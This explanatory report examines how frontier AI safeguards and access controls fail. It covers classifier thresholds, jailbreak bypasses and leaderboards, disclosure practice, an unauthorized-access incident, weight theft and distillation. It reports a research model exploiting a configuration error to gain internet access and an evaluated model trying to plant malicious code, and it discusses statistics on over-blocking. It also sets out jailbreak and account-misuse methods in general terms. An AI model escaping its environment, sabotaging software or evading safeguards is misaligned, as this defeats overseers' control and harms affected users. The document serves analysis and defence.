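# How safeguards and staged access to frontier AI can fail

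## What stands between a user and a model's dangerous abilities

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what current technology can do. Most people use one as a hosted service, meaning the developer runs the model on computers it owns or rents and users send it requests over the internet. By 2026 the strongest models could find unknown security flaws in software and write programs to exploit them, and they had also become more skilled in biology. People who defend networks or design medicines want these abilities, and so do criminals. Developers therefore use safeguards, which are technical measures to stop a model from giving harmful help, and access controls, which are rules about who may use a model or one of its abilities, together with the enforcement of those rules.

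METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with published policies for severe risks. The earliest policy dates only from September 2023. All twelve companies promise protective measures for the models they deploy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

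Refusing every request on a dangerous subject would also block legitimate users, because much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning useful both for protection or research and for attack. Anthropic, a US developer, gives an example from gene therapy, which uses the shells of simple viruses to carry genes into cells. Without explicit training for the task, its newest models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a shell. Drug designers need this skill, but someone designing a dangerous virus could also use it.

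How dangerous an answer is also depends on what the person could have done without it. Capability gain, or uplift, is how far a model's help takes someone beyond the tools already available. A novice gains almost nothing from a model that repeats a textbook chapter, but may gain a lot from one that works out why their experiment keeps failing. Companies measure uplift against different baselines. In the policies that METR quotes, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anthropic asks whether the person could have received the help from other sources, such as search engines. If a rival's model already gives everyone the same help, a new model may still count as dangerous when compared with the tools of 2021, but might not under Anthropic's wording.

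On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, as Axios also reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic sells Fable to the public with the full set of safeguards. It lifts some of them for Mythos, which it restricts to vetted users, at first a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The company kept this arrangement for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Adorno (2026) compared in September in *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1*. A member of the public who uses Fable is therefore using a model with Mythos's hacking ability, and only the safeguards and the access rules keep that ability out of reach.

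### The path of a request

A security engineer might ask a hosted model to find flaws in the code of her employer's web server and to write a program proving that one is exploitable. A thief might make the same request about the same server in the same words.

A user's account affects what they can get from a model before any system reads their request. At Anthropic, it determines whether the person can use Mythos at all. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also adjusts the model's behaviour to the account. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the protections around its GPT-6 Astra model, the model refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. These checks depend on how much the developer knows about the person behind the account.

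The next safeguard is the input classifier. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous; an input classifier reads requests. When Fable's classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic has a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead and tells the user about the switch. Axios reports that Anthropic uses Opus 4.8 because it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. On Fable, the input classifier would probably block the server request, whether the engineer or the thief had sent it.

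Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers broad. It acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests, and says they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. In its own evaluations, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Nobody in those runs tried to evade them, though, so the result is evidence of broad coverage but little evidence of how well they would resist a determined opponent.

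A request that gets through reaches the model itself, which has had refusal training to teach it to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, the thief rewords the request, and a model that declined the plain version writes the program. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, while a narrow one unblocks a single behaviour. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it leaves about one test request in twelve for other safeguards to catch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore treats the model's own resistance to jailbreaks as one layer among several, where a layer is any single safeguard or access control that a misuser must get past.

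An output classifier then checks what the model has written. It can catch cases that an input classifier misses, because an innocent-looking question sometimes leads to a harmful answer. But the service has to either hold text back until the classifier has checked it or cut an answer off partway. Anthropic describes Fable's classifiers together, as systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding, without specifying which of them check requests and which check answers. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers to its defences. These examine the numerical signals inside the model while it is working, rather than the text of the request or answer.

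The developer can still review the logs after a model has answered. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic that reaches the models through other companies' platforms. It rules out using these records to train new models, and keeps them to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests that are each harmless when read alone. In cases involving violence, OpenAI has people examine flagged activity in context. If they find an offence that warrants a ban, the company may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. These reviews come too late to stop the first successful request, but they can stop later ones.

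Every protection described so far, except refusal training, runs outside the model. The model itself is its weights, the numbers produced by training, and whoever holds them can run and alter it. An intruder who copied Fable's weights onto their own servers would face no account checks or classifiers, and Anthropic would have no logs of their use. Refusal training would still be there, because it is part of the weights, but the intruder could try to make the model stop refusing by fine-tuning it, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. A hospital might use the same method to train a general model on its own discharge letters so that it writes in the house style.

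So all the other layers depend on the security around the weights. METR found commitments to this security in eleven of the twelve company policies; the exception was the policy of Naver, a South Korean company. OpenAI encrypts the saved copies of Astra and limits who inside the company can access them. For its partnerships with other countries, OpenAI also lists protection built into the hardware.

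Someone can also copy a hosted model's abilities without stealing the model, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and the resulting copy could have much of the original's ability without its safeguards. Anthropic has identified large-scale distillation attempts. When a request to Fable looks like part of one, Fable's classifiers send it to Opus 4.8 instead.

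### From the company's own staff to anyone with a download

The path above applies to a public service, which is one of several ways to make a model available. These ways differ in how much the developer can still watch, change or withdraw after people start using the model.

A developer has the most control over a model while it stays inside the company. OpenAI divides a model's development and use into research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During research, the company monitors everything its most capable models do. It can retrain a model or change its environment at will, and it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Even so, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September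 to 1 October 2026, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. No outside customers can misuse a model at this stage, but the model's own actions can do harm, and so can an intruder. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development for models at its highest risk level, Critical, whether or not the company plans to release them.

The next group of users is vetted partners. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations received an earlier preview of Mythos, from April 2026. They could move to Mythos 5 at its launch. For them, Anthropic has replaced a safeguard with an access control. The classifier no longer blocks the server request, because Anthropic has already decided to trust the organisation that sends it. Anthropic can also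 lift safeguards for only some subjects. A planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards on. OpenAI similarly reserved advanced security work with Astra for a small group of testers before widening access to more defenders.

After lifting safeguards for a partner, the developer still holds the weights, and its 30-day logs cover Mythos as well as Fable. It can also close the partner's account or restore the safeguards, but it cannot take back a working exploit that the partner has already received.

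A public service has far more users, and the developer knows far less about most of them, so it relies on classifiers and refusals. It can still monitor use, though mostly through automated systems. It can also change the safeguards without changing the model. At launch, Anthropic expected to narrow Fable's classifiers as it learned which harmless requests they were catching. The developer can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic later did when it suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before restoring it. A suspension prevents further use, but users keep any answers they have already saved.

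Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so weight security no longer limits who can use it. When people run a copy on their own machines, the developer receives no requests to log, and classifiers help only if those people choose to run them too. The developer can publish a better-protected version and take down the original, but people can keep using the copies they already have. A thief who steals a model's weights can use them just as freely, though perhaps only one group has them, at least at first.

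*Frontier AI regulation* (2023) described the difficulties at the two ends of this range three years before Fable's launch. It is hard to robustly prevent misuse of a deployed model, and it is hard to stop a model's capabilities from spreading. A jailbreak of Fable and a theft of its weights would both be failures of protection, but they would leave Anthropic in very different positions. Such failures differ in what failed, how much was released, and whether the developer can reverse it. The failure may be in a classifier, the model's refusals, the vetting of a partner, the security of the weights, or several of these together. It may release one answer, a whole class of answers, or the entire model. The developer may be able to reverse it by repairing a classifier or closing an account, or the capability may already be beyond the developer's reach.

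## How technical safeguards fail

A technical safeguard fails when someone it was meant to stop gets harmful help from a model. Jailbreaks get most of the attention, but users can also get this help by asking directly, by asking for something outside the safeguard's scope, or by using a model that isn't running the safeguard. These failures need different fixes, so it helps to distinguish them.

### Bypasses, misjudgements, gaps and missing safeguards

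In a bypass, someone uses a jailbreak to defeat a working safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. The Decoder reports that AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks that the model carries out over many steps.

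A classifier can misjudge a harmful request and let it pass even when the user hasn't tried to trick it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases in a test, so it missed about one cybersecurity case in five. OpenAI deliberately filled the test with difficult and borderline cases, so the miss rate on blatant requests is probably lower.

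Some harmful behaviour falls outside a safeguard's scope. Anthropic lists several activities that Fable 5's cyber classifiers do not cover, including cryptocurrency wallet theft and scams that involve no malware. Separate classifiers block some of the listed activities, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. If a scammer gets help because no classifier covers the request, Anthropic would have to change the rules, because training the cyber classifier to apply its existing rules better would not fix the problem.

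Developers put much more work into preventing some harms than others, so some safeguards are weaker. In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies said his team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but only about ten minutes for other harmful categories.

A safeguard may also fail because it is off, misconfigured or absent. After AISI reported its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration issue in the deployed version kept AISI from checking how well the final setup worked. Nobody has shown that the issue let anyone misuse the model.

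Testers sometimes switch safeguards off to see everything a model can do. AISI did so in a set of cyber evaluations that also gave the models internet access. Lagonsin reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026) that the worst incident was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The testers had removed the misuse filters without putting enough protection in their place. This was not an ordinary misuse failure, because the filters were off by design and no outsider had asked for the attack. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) it described the controls it had since added, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring during tests.

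A developer may also decide that a model does not need a particular safeguard. OpenAI runs its new activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not on Luna, the cheapest of the three models, because it matches safeguards to each model's abilities. This is reasonable if OpenAI has measured Luna's abilities correctly.

### Setting a classifier's threshold

A classifier typically scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer blocks requests that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. No threshold can block every harmful request and allow every harmless one if some harmless requests score as high as some harmful ones, as often happens in dual-use fields. For example, a security engineer and a thief who send the same words about the same server get the same score unless the classifier also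 has information about who they are.

Anthropic handles this uncertainty with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including some that it knows are probably harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. The company was willing to frustrate some users to release the model's other abilities widely.

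Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
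| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

Penetration testing, in the second row, means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Security professionals do this every day, and Anthropic accepts that whether such an attack is a crime depends on who is doing it and under what authority.

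The boundary between high-risk and low-risk flaw-finding also changes over time. If other widely available models become able to find a certain type of flaw, Anthropic has less reason to stop Fable from finding it. It is also hard to tell from a request to check code how obscure any flaws will be, so that judgement may have to be left to the output classifier.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may get only requests in the margin past the classifier, and those are probably harmless. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic considered all the reported jailbreaks of Fable minor in this sense. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but US government testers also judged the safeguards to be very strong.

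### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can be wrong nearly every time it blocks something. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block about 1,000 harmless requests and at most one harmful one. These rates are invented, but the same arithmetic applies whenever harmful requests are much rarer than false alarms.

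A single block is therefore weak evidence against a user. A developer that banned each account the first time it was blocked would ban about 1,000 innocent people for each wrongdoer. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would only lower that number to about 100.

A second check can reduce wrongful blocks. OpenAI first runs a fast classifier that only checks whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. It sends flagged conversations to a slower model, which assesses whether the content is dangerous and blocks it if so. In the example above, a second check that cleared nine in ten of the harmless requests would reduce the wrongful blocks from about 1,000 to about 100. But harmful requests that the classifier misses never reach the second model.

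Better training can improve the trade-off between usefulness and safety, which moving a threshold cannot do. OpenAI tests how its models respond to biology requests without help from outside classifiers. GPT-5.4 avoided needless refusals on 69.6% of the harmless requests and GPT-5.5 on 91.7%, while the share of safe responses to the most severe requests hardly changed, from 96.1% to 95.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 98.9% on the harmless requests, but its share of safe responses to the most severe ones fell to 94.3%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. This means that unsafe responses to those requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%.

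### The cost of blocking too much

Over-blocking is a different sort of failure from the one defined at the start of this section. It gives no one harmful help, but it prevents people the developer wants to serve from getting the model they wanted.

Safeguards can fail by blocking harmless requests, as Fable 5's biology safeguards did. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so people who asked about a lab result or a symptom got an answer from a weaker model. The company's tests had indicated that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate such work from ordinary biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, describes users whose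 harmless requests set off the safeguards, with some sessions stopping in the middle of a task.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules that define which content to block, describing the harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model.

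This large reduction suggests that most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary, but it does not measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic checked that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no miss rate in its announcement. Fable also continued to hand over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists therefore still could not use it for their research.

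Over-blocking also makes a model harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This was the second-best result, but when the testers counted blocked answers as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped to 94th place. The first score is a better measure of what the underlying model knows, but a scientist using it at the time would have got results closer to the second.

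Fable notifies users when it switches models, so they at least learn of these blocks. Anthropic originally hid another safeguard, which limited help with developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that after complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Hiding a safeguard may make it harder for misusers to probe, but a legitimate user who gets a poor answer cannot tell that a safeguard was responsible, and so is unlikely to report the mistake.

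Comparisons between models need to count both the harmful requests a model answers and the harmless ones it refuses, since a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), a safety index, combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. It gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, because these concern subjects that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement, so it does not yet test the borderline cases where thresholds cause the most trouble.

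### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Developers have usually described their safeguards in their own terms, often by comparison with their previous model. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI published a direct comparison across companies, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same attacks on four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

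The team combined 67 known jailbreaking methods, most of them adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500. The team tested whether the attacks could extract help with 360 harmful goals, split evenly among chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

To save resources, the team first tried each attack on only eight goals per domain. Attacks that succeeded on at least half of them went on to a second test with 24 new goals, and those that passed went on to a third test with all 72 goals in the domain. The team called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 goals.

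| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one domain. If Fable refuses an attacker, they could try Grok, so strong safeguards on one model do little to keep an ability from attackers if a comparable model has weak ones. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack as working in every domain. But the technical report gives $58 as the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and most of those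 found at random worked in only one.

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The team checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or how much they would help. Grading errors probably make the weaker models look slightly better than they are. People who reviewed 600 of the responses found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks but had counted only 2.3% of the failed ones as successes.

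The main limitation of the results for the two strongest models, Fable and Sol, is that every attack was fixed in advance. The team left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's behaviour, which need more resources but work better against strong defences. A score of zero therefore shows that the two models withstood a broad set of common attacks, but not that they would withstand a specialist who keeps adapting the attack.

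In every round of testing that the GPT-5.6 Sol system card describes, AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI let AISI's testers see the exact policy wording, the monitoring model's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked, so a real attacker without that access would presumably need longer. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

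FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 either, but AISI had found one in six hours. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. That second result is limited evidence that the safeguards work, because it covers only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about.

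Safeguards have nonetheless improved. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the earlier one in about ten minutes with a public attack, while the later one took more than seven hours. He credits targeted work by the companies rather than greater capability, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break in a large public competition. But as of his December 2025 talk, his team had broken every model it had tested.

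Newer models have low but nonzero failure rates in tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance for biological weapons requests was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are not comparable with FAR.AI's, because Gray Swan counts an attempt as successful even if it does not work across a whole domain.

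A low success rate per attempt also matters less if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, 24 attempts would give roughly even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may notice the pattern and close the account. But developers still need to watch for repeated attempts as well as block individual requests. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, participants made 5.7 million attempts on a range of models and succeeded in 2.8% of them. About a quarter of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once.

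### Reporting and repairing a jailbreak

If determined testers can usually find a new jailbreak, much depends on how quickly the developer learns of it and how the developer responds. OpenAI's process is to reproduce a reported jailbreak, change the safeguards and test again. Anthropic has begun taking reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable through HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws to companies. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and has promised to begin deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most serious class.

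Fixing a safeguard can bring back over-blocking. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's cyber safeguards in June 2026, and their report set off the events that led to the model's suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Other developers have left known jailbreaks unfixed. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, in May. A public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked without modification. Attackers with little skill succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts, depending on the subject.

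Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the whole system for reporting jailbreaks works badly. Many developers have no suitable channel for reports. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, if they have such programmes at all. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

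OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which can stop them from discussing a finding even after the company has fixed it. The agreements also leave unclear whether researchers may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks doesn't have these restrictions, but it doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference is due more to government pressure over Fable than to the relative danger of cyberattacks and these weapons.

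They also object that developers grade the reports themselves, usually by unpublished criteria, and have an obvious interest in calling a jailbreak minor. They welcome Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks and want other developers to help extend it to other dangers. Gleave also has an interest, because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and publishes the leaderboard. But his complaint about missing channels is easy to check against the companies' published rules and does not depend on his organisation's test results.

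Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a programme built for ordinary software flaws is unsuited to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Both positions have some support. Anthropic trained its new classifier within about two weeks of the Amazon report, but AISI expected to find more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 similar to those that OpenAI had just fixed. Unlike a software patch, which can often close a flaw completely, a retrained classifier may leave close variants of the same attack working, so publishing the details afterwards is riskier.

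Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal accounts for this risk. Researchers would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but could describe their findings in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. In the long run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by one standard and alert every affected company at once. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process. Developers can still choose whether to respond to these reports.

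## How access controls fail

An access control fails when the wrong person holds access that looks legitimate, such as a thief using an account the developer trusts. This differs from a safeguard failure, in which a model gives an answer it should have withheld. The safeguards may be working as designed, so a developer could fix every known jailbreak and still help the thief.

A thief who wants an exploit for a company's web server could get one through a failure of safeguards or of access controls. If he rewords the request until Fable answers, a safeguard has failed, and Anthropic can retrain its classifier. If he instead logs in to a security engineer's Mythos account and asks plainly, the model answers because Anthropic allows such answers on that account. The engineer needs the same answers, so retraining a classifier would not help, and Anthropic has to find out that someone else is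 using her account.

What an intruder gets, and whether the developer can take it back, depends on how the control failed:

| Failure | What the intruder gets | How the developer might notice | Can the developer cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken vetting: the developer approves someone it should have rejected | An account with reduced safeguards | Requests that do not fit the stated purpose | Yes, by closing the account |
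| A vetted user who turns: the approval was right at the time | The same kind of account | A tip from an employer or a victim, since the requests may look normal | Yes, by closing the account |
| Stolen or shared credentials | Whatever the real owner's account allows | Unfamiliar locations, or a jump in use | Yes, by replacing the password or key |
| A contractor's environment | Any model that the contractor's systems can reach | The contractor's records, or a tip | Yes, once the developer knows the route |
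| Theft of the weights | The model itself | Traces of the break-in, but not the later use | No |
| Distillation | Answers in bulk, and then a partial copy of the model | Repetitive requests across many accounts | The collecting, but not the copy |

### Approved users and borrowed accounts

Developers vet applicants by checking who they are and what they say they will do, so a criminal with a plausible employer and research plan may pass. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which is mainly about rival companies copying its models, lists educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups as the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has tightened its checks on all three. It doesn't say whether any of the fraudulent accounts had reduced safeguards, but security research programmes are an obvious target for impostors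 because participants have a ready explanation for asking how to attack something.

A vetted user can also begin to misuse their access. A penetration tester whom a developer rightly approved in March may decide in October to sell a flaw to criminals instead of reporting it. Her requests may not change. The developer lifted the classifiers so that she could ask for exploits, so another such request is weak evidence against her. The first sign of misuse may come when a victim traces an attack back to her. The developer's own employees can misuse their access too, and some of them can reach models that no customer has seen.

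Someone who steals a password or an API key can do anything the owner's account allows. An API key is a code that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the customer. The developer may notice the theft if requests suddenly come from another country or at ten times the owner's usual rate. A colleague who borrows a login in the same office leaves few such signs.

Detecting account misuse requires records, but some business customers insist that the developer keep none of their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system Anthropic introduced for such customers that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This monitoring can catch a suspicious request as it arrives. But if an account's owner discovers a theft weeks later and nobody kept the earlier requests, investigators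 may be unable to work out what the thief obtained.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model and the forerunner of Mythos 5, without passing any vetting. They gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, which The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dates to 7 April 2026. They had been using the model for two weeks when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, and they still had access.

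One member of the group had permission to use some of Anthropic's models because they had worked for a contractor that evaluated them. The group used this permission and correctly guessed where Anthropic hosted the new model, helped by details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers.

The unauthorized users seem to have done little with Mythos. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which reposts extracts from the Bloomberg story, describes them building simple websites. They avoided cybersecurity requests, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't detect them. They also claimed access to several other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems.

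Bloomberg viewed documents that supported the story, but the reassuring parts come from an anonymous source who appears to be the contract worker. That person had a strong incentive to describe the group as harmless. Anthropic could check that description if it or the contractor kept logs of the requests.

The group's caution also shows that monitoring for dangerous requests will not flag an unauthorized user who asks for something harmless, such as a website. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that it learned of the problem from outside rather than from its own monitoring. A check on which models each contractor may use would have helped more here than a better classifier, because the worker's permission was real but apparently covered a model that Anthropic had not meant to include.

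In an interview for *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, said he considered a leak nearly inevitable. Anthropic had limited the preview to about 40 companies at that point, but Lindner estimated that thousands of people inside them probably had access. If 3,000 people had access, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%. These rates are invented, but they show why vetting organisations gives limited protection if each then admits hundreds of people.

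Lindner went further and said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had, but he offered no direct evidence. One member of the forum group already held valid permission, an advantage that an ordinary outsider lacks. A state could recruit such a person, but the incident doesn't show that any state did.

### Theft of the weights

Everyone in the Mythos Preview group still had to send requests to computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it found how they were getting in. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those computers, and changing every password at Anthropic afterwards would not affect the copy.

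The developer has the best chance of noticing the theft of a frontier model's weights while it is happening, because the weights take up a great deal of storage and copying them out may cause an unusually large transfer of data. Afterwards, the developer may not learn that someone is using the copy unless an attack comes to light. The thief needs expensive hardware to run the model and does not receive the developer's later improvements. But a model that can write working exploits remains dangerous for some time without those improvements, because many organisations are slow to patch their software.

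Getting into a developer's network can be easier than getting the model weights. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that outside researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. They reached some sales, human resources and IT data, including staff pay details and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

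According to Anthropic, the researchers did not access source code, customer conversations or model weights. This is mildly reassuring about how well the company separates its office systems from its models. However, internal messages and staff details would help someone plan a second attempt, for example by making it easier to pose as an employee.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company can distil a stronger model without breaking into it, by asking it questions and training a weaker model on the answers. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts, and use the grades as rewards in further training. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects when competitors distil Claude in breach of its terms of service.

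Anthropic might willingly answer any single request in such a campaign. Its example is a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with transparent reasoning, which looks ordinary on its own. When variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, somebody is probably collecting training data. A classifier that looks for dangerous content has nothing to block, because no single answer is harmful. The failure is in the control over who may use the model and for what purpose.

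In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so many of these accounts may not have stood out when judged one at a time.

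Anthropic identified the accounts by what they had in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and the metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

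Closing accounts did not stop the distillation campaigns. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, so the companies bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

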